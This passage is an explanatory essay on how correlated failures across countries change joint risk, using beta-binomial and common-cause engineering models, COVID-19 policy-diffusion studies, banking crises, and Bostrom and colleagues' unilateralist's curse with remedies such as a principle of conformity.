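If one failure sets off others, the main danger is misreading the record. The later failures don't affect the chance of a first one, but they do raise the average number per country. Suppose each country has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of starting an accident in a given year, and each of these accidents leads to nine more elsewhere, perhaps because governments have copied one another's mistakes. About 1 per cent of countries then have an accident in an average year. Someone who used that 1 per cent as p and assumed independence would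 calculate an 86 per cent chance of at least one accident in a year, when the real chance is 18 per cent.

### Correlation and the effective number of countries

Correlation, written ρ, is a common measure of the link between two countries. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If both countries have the same probability of failure, p, the chance that one fails given that the other has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.1, a failure in one country raises the other's risk from 1 to 10.9 per cent.

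However, the correlation between pairs does not determine the joint risk. Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out the highest possible joint risk when every pair of countries is independent but larger groups may not be. For N countries with the same p, it is the smaller of 1 and Np − (N − 1)p². If p is 1 in 195, this comes to 99.5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under full independence. The world would reach the higher figure if exactly one country failed in 99.5 per cent of years, all 195 failed together once in about 38,000 years, and none failed in the remaining years. Any two countries would then fail together just as often as two independent ones, so a researcher who checked only pairs would find nothing unusual.

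If p, each country's annual chance of failure, is 1 per cent and every pair of countries has a correlation of 0.1, the chance that at least one country fails in a year can be anything from about 9 to 100 per cent. It is lowest if 22 or 23 countries fail together in roughly nine years out of a hundred and none fail in the other years. Getting a single answer requires specifying how the shared p varies.

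The beta-binomial model does this by drawing p from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average of p is a/(a + b), and the correlation between countries is 1/(a + b + 1). For an average of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. With these values, p is below 0.01 per cent more than half the time, but above 5 per cent about 6 per cent of the time.

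The chance that no country fails is a product with one factor for each country:

P(no catastrophe) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next country stays safe given that all the earlier ones did. The first is 8.91/9, or 99 per cent, the same as if the countries were independent. The second is 9.91/10, or 99.1 per cent, because the first country's safety is slight evidence that p is low. The factor rises to 99.96 per cent by the 195th country. Multiplied together, the factors give 75 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 25 per cent.

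About 28 independent countries with a 1 per cent risk each would have the same joint risk. This is the effective number of countries, the number of independent countries that would give the same probability of at least one event as the real, linked ones. If P is the joint risk, the effective number is:

log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

In the earlier examples, the effective number is about 67 when p is either 0 or 2 per cent, and about 10 when there is a one-in-ten chance that p is 10 per cent.

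Survey statisticians have a better-known way of converting correlated units into a smaller number of independent ones. Interviewing ten people in one village gives less information than interviewing ten people in ten villages, because neighbours resemble each other, so statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ. For 195 countries (N) and a correlation of 0.1 (ρ), the design effect is 20.4, which makes the 195 countries equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

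| Correlation between each pair | Chance of at least one catastrophe (beta-binomial, average p of 1%) | Effective number of countries | 195 divided by the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 195 | 195 |
| 0.01 | 66% | 108 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 28 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ because they measure different things. The design effect shows how precisely someone could estimate the average risk from one year's failures in all 195 countries. For that purpose, the 195 countries give only as much information as about 10 independent ones. Putting 10 into the formula for the joint risk would give about 9 per cent, near the bottom of the range that this correlation allows, instead of 25 per cent.

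When countries' risks are correlated, adding more countries raises the joint risk slowly. With a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a joint risk of 25 per cent for 195 countries and 39 per cent for 1,950. If the countries were independent, a catastrophe in at least one of the 1,950 would be practically certain.

The effective number of independent countries also depends on the period. If the new technology is either permanently harmless or permanently dangerous, the joint risk over ten years is 50 per cent. This equals the risk from 69 independent country-years, or about seven independent countries over the decade. For a single year, the effective number was 67.

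### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers deal with the same problem when they install backup equipment for safety. A power station may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but a flood could stop both. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* explains that such failures matter because they can defeat the purpose of having a backup. It credits the nuclear industry with leading work on the subject, beginning with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

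The simplest method is the beta-factor model (unrelated to the beta distribution). It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose each of the station's two pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, there is a 0.01 per cent chance that both fail. If β is 10 per cent, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a shared cause stops both, plus a chance of about 0.008 per cent that both fail separately. The total is almost eleven times the independent figure. A third pump would help very little, because the shared cause would stop it too.

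According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model has become the usual choice because IEC 61508, a safety standard, includes it. Engineers can estimate β, the share of failures that have a common cause, from past records. If they have few records, they can score a design on features that make shared failures less likely, such as separate rooms or parts from different manufacturers. If they can identify a shared cause, such as a single power supply, they can model it separately and use β for the causes they cannot list.

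For 195 countries with a 1 per cent risk each, a β of 10 per cent gives a joint risk of 83 per cent, only slightly below the 86 per cent for independent countries. Yet the correlation between any two countries is about 0.1, the same as in the beta-binomial example, where the joint risk was 25 per cent. A mixture of two possible worlds, one harmless and one dangerous, can also have this correlation, with a joint risk that is lower still.

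| Model with a correlation of about 0.1 and an average p of 1% | At least one country fails | Average number of failures in a year that has any | All 195 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-factor, β = 10% | 83% | 2.4 | 0.1% |
| Beta-binomial | 25% | 7.8 | Practically impossible |
| 9% chance that p is 11% for all, otherwise 0 | 9% | 21 | Practically impossible |

The beta-factor model suits a rare shock, such as a solar storm that disables power grids, that hits every country on top of its ordinary accidents. The other two suit a new technology whose danger nobody has measured. For a weakest-link danger, the choice between them changes the joint risk by a factor of nine. If harm stays within the country where it starts and the feared outcome is that every country is harmed, only the beta-factor model gives a risk worth worrying about, because a single shock can reach everyone.

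Pumps fail often enough for engineers to see which failures had a shared cause. The laboratory estimates rest on four infections, so it is hard to measure p and even harder to measure the share that came from common causes. Even an accurate correlation between countries would leave the joint risk very uncertain without some account of how the common cause works.

### When the rare event is a discovery

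For good events, by contrast, dependence worsens the world's prospects. Suppose all 195 countries look for a cure by the same approach, which has a 50 per cent chance of being hopeless and otherwise gives each country a 2 per cent chance of success. Each country's overall chance is then 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one finds the cure is 49 per cent. If the countries had independent 1 per cent chances, it would be 86 per cent.

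But dependence helps when every country has to succeed. If each country has a 99 per cent chance of completing a task, the chance that all 195 complete it is 14 per cent when they are independent. That rises to 51 per cent if the chance of failure is either 0 for all of them or 2 per cent for all of them, and to 99 per cent if they all succeed or fail together.

Estimates of whether intelligent life exists elsewhere show how badly a large number of chances can mislead. Our galaxy has so many stars that many people expect intelligent life to have arisen around some of them, even if it is very unlikely around any given one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) tested this reasoning in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* with a simple model, in which the chance of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using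 the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number with intelligent life is 100, and the chance that there are none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Drawing the nine factors at random instead gave an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The expected number still averaged 100, but largely because of a few draws in which life was very common. In half of all draws, the expected number was below about nine. For someone who did not know the factors, the stars were not independent chances, because the same unknown factors applied to all of them.

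Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined published values for the real factors. The average was 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, yet there was a 30 per cent chance that the expected number was below one. Someone who looked only at the average would think it absurd that humanity might be alone.

Unlike stars, countries can try different approaches. If all 195 use one approach that has an even chance of being hopeless, the chance of a cure is 49 per cent, as before. If they divide between two such approaches that succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 68 per cent. With four approaches it is 78 per cent. But if the approaches were different designs of a technology that might cause a catastrophe, dividing the countries between two of them would likewise raise the joint risk from 49 to 68 per cent.

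## How far countries act alike in practice

Dividing countries between different approaches only helps if governments are willing to differ, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks they mostly are not. His Overcoming Bias blog post *The World Forager Elite* starts from a book which argues that American regulation killed nuclear power and held back aviation. Hanson finds this explanation incomplete because there are dozens of other countries, and if one gives up a useful technology, its rivals should want it even more. He concludes that something must have led the others to regulate in the same way.

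Hanson argues that elites around the world talk to one another, form a consensus, and press officials everywhere to follow it. Regulators go along because they would be blamed far more for a failure if they had done something unusual. He compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed on what to do, and then all did it because anyone who held out would lose status. If he is right, the 195 countries should have roughly the same policy at any given time and change it together when the consensus changes, so policy should vary much more over time than between countries.

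Hanson gives examples from several fields. In his account, the United States once treated radio frequencies as property, then brought them under government control, and nearly every other country copied this control and kept it for decades. Many people expected China to allow human cloning when other countries would not, but it didn't. Most countries also obstruct public prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In his most dramatic example, COVID-19, public health authorities were planning in early 2020 to treat the new virus much like earlier ones, but within weeks most of the world had turned to lockdowns and masks.

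Some of these examples are weaker than others. Hanson concedes that major powers may have put pressure on other countries over nuclear power, because it is close to weapons technology, and that few countries could afford to develop it in their own way. Countries also differ a great deal in their use of nuclear power. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. New Zealand broke with the usual approach to radio frequencies in 1989 by creating rights that companies could buy and sell.

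A commenter on the post suggests that rules in most industries converge on best practice. Hanson had already argued against this, saying that the usual policies are often not obviously right and that regulators sometimes all change their minds without strong new evidence. The second point is doubtful for COVID-19, because hospitals in northern Italy filled with patients between early February and mid-March 2020, and every government could see it on the news.

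### Challenge trials

Hanson also wrote that every country had rejected challenge trials and had not allowed even small experiments. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. This can show quickly whether a vaccine works, because researchers don't have to wait for thousands of people to catch the disease by chance.

Hanson was wrong about Britain. An ethics committee approved a British study in February 2021, and in March researchers at the Royal Free Hospital in London dripped the virus into the first volunteers' noses (Rosenheck, 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). Hanson seems to have written his post before the approval, since he says the 2020 change of policy happened "back in February". But the British team had already been preparing for months when the committee approved its study.

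Challenge trials are a best-shot case, so one willing country can be enough. But the British study came too late for most supporters' purpose. Scientists and ethicists first proposed challenge trials in March 2020, hoping to get a vaccine months sooner. Pfizer and Moderna began large ordinary trials in July and reported in November that their vaccines were more than 90 per cent effective, and the United States authorised both in December. The British researchers could still learn about the infection itself and prepare to test later vaccines, but Hanson was right on the narrower claim that no country had used a challenge trial to speed up the first ones.

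His explanation fits less well. According to Rosenheck, the US National Institutes of Health made a strain of the virus for the purpose and wrote a study plan, as did Johnson & Johnson with a Dutch university hospital, though neither ran a trial during the pandemic. So three teams in different countries had taken the idea seriously. Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca had little to gain from it, because public money had sped up ordinary trials and infections were so common that participants soon caught the virus anyway. Several companies could arrive at these reasons separately.

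But fear of blame also counted. The risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer was eventually put at about 1 in 250,000, based on the British team's figures, but critics worried that a single bad outcome could damage public trust in vaccines. Sponsors had their own reputations to consider. This fear is close to the motive Hanson attributes to regulators.

### How policies spread

Political scientists had been studying this kind of copying long before the pandemic. They call it policy diffusion, the process by which one country's adoption of a policy makes its adoption elsewhere more likely. *The value conflict between freedom and security*, a study of COVID-19 policies in democracies and autocracies, lists four mechanisms that researchers have proposed:

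- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it has seen the policy work elsewhere.
- Competition: a government adopts a policy to avoid losing trade or investment to a rival, as when one country cuts its tax on company profits and its neighbours follow.
- Coercion: a stronger state or an international lender makes the policy a condition of something the country needs.
- Emulation: a government adopts a policy because others have it, whether or not it has worked for them.

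Hanson's argument is mainly about emulation, although the pressure he suspects in the case of nuclear power would be coercion.

Learning and emulation can make countries equally alike but give them very different chances of a good outcome. Suppose ten countries each try a different policy against a new disease, and each policy has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The other 185 wait for the results, then all copy the same successful policy. All ten policies fail only 1 time in 1,024, so the world almost always ends up with one that works. If instead 194 countries immediately copy whatever the first one does, the whole world has a 50 per cent chance of adopting a policy that fails. Nearly every country ends up with the same policy in both cases, so the similarity alone doesn't show whether they learned or emulated.

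The mechanisms are hard to tell apart in real data. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 articles about how public health policies spread, found that only 22 mentioned any mechanism. Learning appeared in 16 of them, emulation in eight, competition in six and coercion in four. To measure learning, some researchers looked at whether a policy had succeeded elsewhere, while others counted how many bordering governments had adopted it the year before, a count that would be just as high if the governments were copying one another blindly.

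### COVID-19 restrictions in rich countries

Researchers have unusually good data on what governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic, because a team at Oxford recorded restrictions around the world day by day. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) used these records in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* to study 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Four of the five measures they examined spread to about 80 per cent of the countries within two weeks in March 2020, even though the virus had reached some countries much earlier than others.

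To find out what drove the timing, they analysed 138 decisions, taken between 15 January and 30 March, to bring in nationwide measures such as closing schools or cancelling public events. Using a method from medical research on survival, they counted time from the day of each country's first confirmed case and estimated how various factors changed the rate at which countries adopted a measure. The result for each factor is a hazard ratio, where 2 means that countries adopt at twice the rate and 0.5 means half the rate.

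| Factor | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| One more country in the same region has adopted the measure | 1.32 | Yes |
| Democracy score higher by 1 point out of 100 | 0.94 | Barely |
| One more hospital bed per 1,000 people | 0.70 | Yes |
| Population density 2.7 times as high | 2.01 | Yes |
| One more COVID-19 death per 100,000 people | 0.10 | No |

For each additional country in its region that had adopted a measure, a country adopted it at 1.32 times the rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54), so three more adopters would correspond to about 2.3 times the rate. A country's own deaths did not reliably predict when it would act. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments may have acted to prevent an epidemic instead of waiting for one.

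They also found that stronger democracies were slower to act but followed their neighbours more closely. In the version of their model that lets the link with neighbours vary by democracy score, one more adoption in the region is associated with an adoption rate about 1.2 times as high for a country scoring 70, and about 1.5 times as high for one scoring 90.

Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2023), in *Contagious COVID‐19 policies*, used daily data from 2020 for countries around the world, not just those in the OECD. They found that governments imitated their geographic neighbours, countries with similar politics and countries that shared their language. Georgia Tech's *Matisoff Co-Authors Article on Why Covid-19 Policies Change* (2022) quotes their explanation that following peers spares politicians some of the burden of a contentious decision when nobody knows what a policy will do.

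*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022, using an index of how strict each country's restrictions were. When a country's neighbours tightened their rules, it tended to tighten its own within days. There was no detectable effect when neighbours relaxed their rules, although Sebhatu and colleagues had expected governments to follow one another in lifting restrictions too. The pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions.

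*Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article by one of the three researchers on the website of ECAEF, a free-market think tank, reports that a rise in the neighbours' average strictness had about twice the effect of an equally unusual rise in a country's own death rate. Policies also spread from the nearest countries, not from those that had contained the virus best, which suggests that governments were copying their neighbours rather than learning from what worked.

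The article offers several reasons why reopening did not spread. Emergency committees and prominent experts owed their standing to the crisis. The public overestimated the danger of reopening and underestimated the harm done by measures such as closing schools. Leaders who had defended strict rules did not want to look inconsistent. These reasons are plausible, but the finding is only about when governments acted. The article's conclusion that governments probably kept restrictions for too long also depends on how much good the restrictions did.

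Even so, if countries copy each other's closures but not their reopenings, restrictions can last longer without anyone intending it. Suppose five neighbouring countries, deciding on their own, would close their schools on days 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 of an epidemic and reopen them 60 days later. If all five instead close on day 1 but reopen on the dates they would have anyway, their schools are closed for 68 days on average, and for 76 days in the country that would have closed last.

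### Imitation or the same virus

A common cause can also make countries act alike without copying one another. Suppose ten governments watch the same news from abroad and ignore one another's decisions. In the first week, each has a 2 per cent chance of closing its schools on any given day. In the second week the news gets worse, and the daily chance rises to 30 per cent. On average, about one of the ten will have closed its schools by the end of the first week, and about nine by the end of the second. A researcher would see that closures became much more frequent after other countries had closed their schools, and might easily mistake this for imitation.

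The simplest way for researchers to deal with the problem is to control for the number of cases or deaths in each country, so that they compare governments facing similar epidemics. But official counts missed many infections in early 2020, and a sensible government would also have considered the outbreak in Italy, which its own figures did not show.

Sebhatu and colleagues found that policy adoptions in the same region had a stronger effect on a government's decisions than adoptions across the whole OECD. If governments were reacting only to worldwide news, nearby decisions should predict their behaviour no better than distant ones. But the virus also spread between neighbours, so nearby countries had similar reasons to act at similar times.

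Because the study measured time from each country's first case, its method does not automatically remove the effect of events that reached every country on the same date, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. The main results held when the researchers added the declaration to their model, but they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped closely with their other measures.

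Mistur and colleagues used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time so that permanent differences such as geography or wealth cannot distort the result. A similar adjustment for each day can remove the effect of worldwide news by comparing countries only with others on the same date. Neither adjustment removes the effect of a regional outbreak that hits several neighbours at once. In *Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates*, Weill, Stigler and colleagues (2021) re-examined studies of whether restrictions made people stay at home and found that small changes in how researchers set up such models could alter the results. They studied the effects of policies rather than their spread, but the data and methods are similar enough to call for caution.

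Plans made before the pandemic could also produce similar decisions. As *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out, many national pandemic plans already included school closures, so countries that closed their schools at the same time may just have been following their plans. Border closures were not in the plans and are therefore better evidence of diffusion, but Sebhatu and colleagues did not include them among their measures.

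The best evidence for imitation is probably the finding that tightening spread between countries but reopening did not. Outbreaks in neighbouring countries often grow and fade at about the same time, so if governments had only been reacting to the virus, they should have relaxed their rules together too. Another possible explanation is that governments must all act quickly against a sudden threat but can each take their time as it fades. Governments very likely imitated one another, but how much of the similarity this explains is unknown.

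### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were really independent, since several peoples might have copied a custom from the same source. Researchers still call this Galton's problem. If 20 countries have both a certain law and a low crime rate, but 19 of them inherited their laws and social conditions from one colonial power, the evidence that the law works is closer to two observations than to 20.

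The problem affects studies of policy diffusion too. When Sebhatu and colleagues calculated their margin of error, they allowed for links between a single country's decisions, but not for links between countries. Yet their main finding is that countries influence one another, so the true margin is probably wider. The design effect, a correction used in survey statistics, gives a rough idea of how much wider it could be. If the correlation between countries were 0.1, 36 countries would provide only as much information as eight independent ones. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio would widen from 1.13–1.54 to about 0.95–1.8, which includes 1 (no effect). The correction is meant for simple averages and the value of 0.1 is an assumption, so this does not overturn the result, but it suggests that 36 countries is a small sample.

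Galton's problem also makes it harder to learn which policies work. If nearly every country closes its schools in the same two weeks, there are few countries left to compare them with. This is why Hanson complains that the world tries far too few alternatives.

### Where countries differ

Ordinary people's values have grown further apart across countries, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from the rest, although neighbouring countries became more alike. If elites everywhere were forming a single view of what is right, one might expect ordinary people's values to be converging too.

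Hanson was writing about elites and regulators, not public opinion, so this does not directly contradict him. But he also suggests that the world's elites are most likely to impose their view when an issue arouses moral feelings, and laws on some of those issues differ widely. More than 30 countries allow same-sex couples to marry, while more than 60 treat homosexual acts as a crime. Hanson's theory seems to work better for technical questions that most voters ignore, such as who may use a radio frequency, than for questions they have strong views on.

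Even in the pandemic, some governments chose different policies from others. Sweden kept its schools open for younger children in the spring of 2020. That autumn, Slovakia tested about two thirds of its population in a single weekend using cheap, fast but less reliable tests, which Hanson lists among the ideas that countries rejected everywhere. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland reopened its ski resorts while Italy kept its own closed. The ECAEF article attributes this to Switzerland's greater confidence that it could cope if infections rose.

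Countries' death rates differed even more than their policies. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) compared deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number expected without a pandemic. It estimated about 120 extra deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. Bolivia had about 735, while Iceland, Australia and Singapore had fewer deaths than expected.

### The shock, the policy and the outcome

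Countries can therefore be closely linked in one respect and hardly at all in another. In the pandemic, they faced almost the same shock and adopted fairly similar policies, but had very different death rates. The joint risk depends on how closely outcomes such as death rates are linked, because the formula covers whether a catastrophe happens in each country, not whether governments behave alike.

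Countries with similar policies can have different outcomes. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied 40 countries during the first wave and estimated that restrictions worked much better in some, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, than in others, such as France and South Africa. Copying a neighbour's closing date can also make outcomes less alike, because the two epidemics may be at different stages. If infections double every three days and two countries close down on the same date, the one two weeks further into its epidemic will have about 25 times as many infections at that point.

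A simple model shows how much the links in policy could matter. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in an outcome comes from the shock, 20 per cent from policy and 50 per cent from local conditions, and that these are unrelated to one another. If all countries share the shock, policies have a correlation of 0.8 and local conditions are independent, then the correlation between outcomes in any two countries is:

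0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.46

Without a link between policies, it would be 0.30, so imitation adds 0.16. If policy accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation, the same amount of imitation would add 0.04. In reality, policies respond to the shock, so the parts are harder to separate than this.

However, large differences in death rates during one pandemic do not show that countries' outcomes are independent. Showing independence would require comparing many years, most of them without a pandemic. Bolivia and Germany had very different death rates in 2020 and 2021, but both had more deaths than expected because of the same virus, which was new to humans. Over a century, their worst years for infectious disease might well coincide, even if one country always suffered more.

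### Banking crises

*Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (2018), by the economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, lists 151 banking crises around the world between 1970 and 2017, about three a year. More than 20 began in 2008, counting some borderline cases, and none began in 2004, 2005 or 2006.

Crises bunch together in some years. If they struck 195 countries independently at the average rate, the chance of more than 20 in a given year would be less than one in ten billion, and the chance of three years in a row without any would be about 1 in 13,000.

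The 2008 financial crisis began in the American housing market. It spread to other countries because European banks had bought securities backed by American mortgages, and because lenders then became unwilling to lend to banks almost anywhere. Similar banking rules probably made this worse. Regulators in many countries had based their rules on the Basel accords, international standards for how much capital banks must hold. When such standards underestimate a risk, banks in many countries can take on too much of it at the same time.

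Yet even in 2008, a crisis began in only slightly more than one country in ten. Canada and Australia, which also followed the Basel accords and had close ties to world financial markets, avoided one. The average country was about seven times as likely to have a crisis that year as in a typical year, but whether it had one still depended largely on its own banks.

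## When one country's judgement decides for all

Some dangers, unlike a banking crisis, begin with a step that a government takes deliberately because it expects to do good, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere or releasing genetically modified mosquitoes. For these dangers, p is the chance that a government mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Each nation considers the idea separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The planet's average temperature falls by almost one degree.

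None of the twenty nations is selfish or reckless. They disagree only about how much good the particles would do, and the nation with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step on its own judgement, harmful steps happen too often. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

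One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

### How errors of judgement add up

In the model, a step has a true value V*, which is positive if the step would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor sees V* plus a random error and takes the step if the sum is positive. If V* is negative, an actor avoids the mistake as long as its error is smaller than −V*. The chance of this is F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. If the errors are independent, all N actors avoid the mistake with probability F(−V*)^N, so:

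P(someone takes the harmful step) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the formula for independent countries again, with p equal to 1 − F(−V*). The table assumes that errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1.

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors | 195 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% | Practically certain |
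| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% | 99% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3% | 23% |

A single government would reject a step with a value of −1 about five times out of six, but if five governments could each take it, at least one probably would. Only about one government in 740 would misjudge a step with a value of −3, but if all 195 could take it, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one did.

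The average of a group's estimates tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate tends to get further from it. The most optimistic of five actors overestimates the value by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of 195 by about 2.7.

Better information helps small groups more than large ones. Halving the errors would cut the chance that at least one of four actors takes a step with a value of −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. With 195 actors, the chance would still be 99 per cent.

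Having many actors is an advantage when a step is good. A single actor would wrongly reject a step with a value of +1 about 16 per cent of the time, while the chance that all five actors reject it is only about 1 in 10,000. The curse has the same cause as this advantage, because having more actors makes it more likely that at least one will take a step, whether it is good or bad.

### When governments make the same mistake

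Governments read many of the same scientific papers and take advice from experts who know one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If Hanson is right about a worldwide elite consensus, the errors may be very similar.

Suppose each government's error is the sum of two parts with equal variance, one that all governments share and one specific to that government. The correlation between any two governments' errors is then 0.5. The table compares this case with fully independent and fully shared errors.

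| Harmful step | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value −1, 5 actors | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Value −1, 195 actors | Practically certain | 89% | 16% |
| Value −3, 195 actors | 23% | 8% | 0.1% |

If all countries make the same errors, the number able to act makes no difference, as with the shared die. This removes both the curse and the advantage of having many actors. The chance that every country rejects a step with a value of +1 is 16 per cent, whether there are five countries or 195.

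Shared errors also make it less useful for governments to pool their estimates. If five governments with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly take a step with a value of −1 only about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 10 per cent if their errors are half shared and 16 per cent if they are fully shared. The last figure is the same as for one government, because the other four estimates add no information.

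### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe several ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail because some actors may not know of each other, or may still disagree when they have the same facts. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. For example, scientists deciding whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious cannot safely ask everyone else who might discover it.

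An actor can allow for the curse without consulting the others by taking the step only if its estimate of the value is more than barely positive. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else takes the step. In that case, the others' estimates must all have been lower, which suggests that its own is too high. Bidders in auctions can protect themselves similarly by offering less than they think an item is worth.

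The best level of caution depends on how often steps are good or bad and on how large the errors in estimating their value are. Bostrom and colleagues work out one case, in which the true values of possible steps and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. By the same method, the threshold for 195 actors is about 2.7.

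With four actors, a threshold of 1 lowers the chance that somebody takes a step with a value of −1, from 50 to 9 per cent. It also lowers the chance that somebody takes a step with a value of +1, from 99.9 to 94 per cent.

With 195 actors and a threshold of 2.7, the chance that any country takes the harmful step is only about 2 per cent, and at least one is practically certain to take the good step. This is much better than one government could do alone. Having many countries therefore need not be a hazard if their errors are independent and all of them are cautious enough.

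However, a few exceptions are enough to undo this. If ten of the 195 governments act on any positive estimate while the rest use the threshold, the chance of the harmful step rises back to about 82 per cent. Governments would also need to know roughly how many others could act and how wrong their own estimates might be, and they rarely have a single number for a policy's value.

Actors can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule allowing only the tallest person to act would remove the bias, although nobody would accept it. Among five actors, that rule would cut the chance of the harmful step from 58 per cent to 16. A majority vote would cut it to about 3 per cent. If a vote is impossible, an actor can follow the result it thinks a vote would probably produce.

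Scientists have sometimes managed to pause research together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they settled on safety guidelines.

Existing laws can serve the same purpose, but mostly within a single country. If each country sets its own law on a dangerous technology, the country most optimistic about the technology is the most likely to allow it, so governments face the same problem.

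Countries holding a vote would also have to decide who should take part. Countries that thought a technology was a bad idea may never have developed it, so a vote among only those able to use it would lean towards its supporters. The vote could include everyone the technology would affect. It could also exclude any country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that country would influence the others without giving up anything.

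### When one country can block a good step

The curse also applies when any one party can block an action. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay.

If a step needs every actor's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. A step with a value of +1 that needs the consent of five actors has a 58 per cent chance of failing because at least one of them wrongly thinks it is harmful. A step with a value of +3 that needs the consent of all 195 countries has a 23 per cent chance of being refused by at least one.

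Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. National interests explain some vetoes, but governments often say they are acting for the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution against Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. An outsider can't easily tell whether such an argument is an honest judgement or an excuse. If it is honest, the remedy is again more caution, which here means vetoing a resolution only when it looks clearly harmful.

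### Whether rational actors would avoid the mistake

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but objects that it applies only to people who act on their own estimate without considering what it would mean if the others had not acted. In its example, any one of a group of scientists can publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or dangerous. Each scientist gets an impression of which it is, and they all want the same outcome.

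Suppose fifteen scientists each form an impression of whether a paper is safe to publish, and each is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a dangerous paper comes out almost 99 per cent of the time. But one scientist's decision to publish matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and under this rule their silence means that all fourteen have unfavourable impressions. The odds are then about 1.6 million to one in favour of the paper being dangerous, so a rational scientist would not publish.

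Yet if all fifteen scientists reason like this, nobody publishes, whatever their impression, and their silence is no longer evidence of what they think. A scientist with a favourable impression would then have good reason to publish. In a stable solution described in the post, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a certain probability, which is about 15 per cent in this example.

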